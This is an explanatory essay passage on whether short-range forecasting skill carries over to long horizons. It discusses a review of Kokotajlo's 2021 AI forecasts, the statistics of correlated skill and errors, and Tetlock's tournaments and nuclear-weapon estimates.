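Accuracy depends on the subject as well as the horizon. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI. The essay's technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. This is only one essay, and people still discuss it partly because it did so well, but that selection less easily explains why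 it did better on some subjects than on others.

Statistics also gives a reason to expect less from the best short-range forecasters at long range. Suppose the correlation between the two skills is 0.5, though the true figure is unknown. Someone two standard deviations above average over months, roughly the top 2%, would then be expected to be only one standard deviation above average over years. That is still good, but about one person in six is at least that good, and the best long-range forecasters might be people no tournament has identified.

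A good short-range record probably has some value at long range. Superforecasters kept their accuracy for a year, and Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster on borders, where specialists had shown no advantage at short range, than on nuclear weapons. They point out that giving a good record no weight would mean being certain that something had made it worthless.

Few people have a long-range forecasting record that would settle this question, mainly because it takes so long to build. Tetlock's tournaments identified the first superforecasters in the early 2010s, so no one has held that title long enough for a 25-year forecast to be scored. Long-range questions were an afterthought even in Tetlock's original project, since few people expected to find any skill at forecasting 25 years ahead.

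If a forecaster answered 100 five-year questions this week, all of them could be scored by the end of 2031, but they would cover the same five years. If the errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 questions would provide about as much information as nine independent ones. A person would need to spread the questions over decades to match Good Judgment's certification requirement at five-year horizons.

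Even a good record may not help with the questions people most want answered. Tetlock's 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2047 and by 2097. The nuclear specialists, who had the better record by 2022, said 29% and 40%, almost the same as the others' 30% and 42%.
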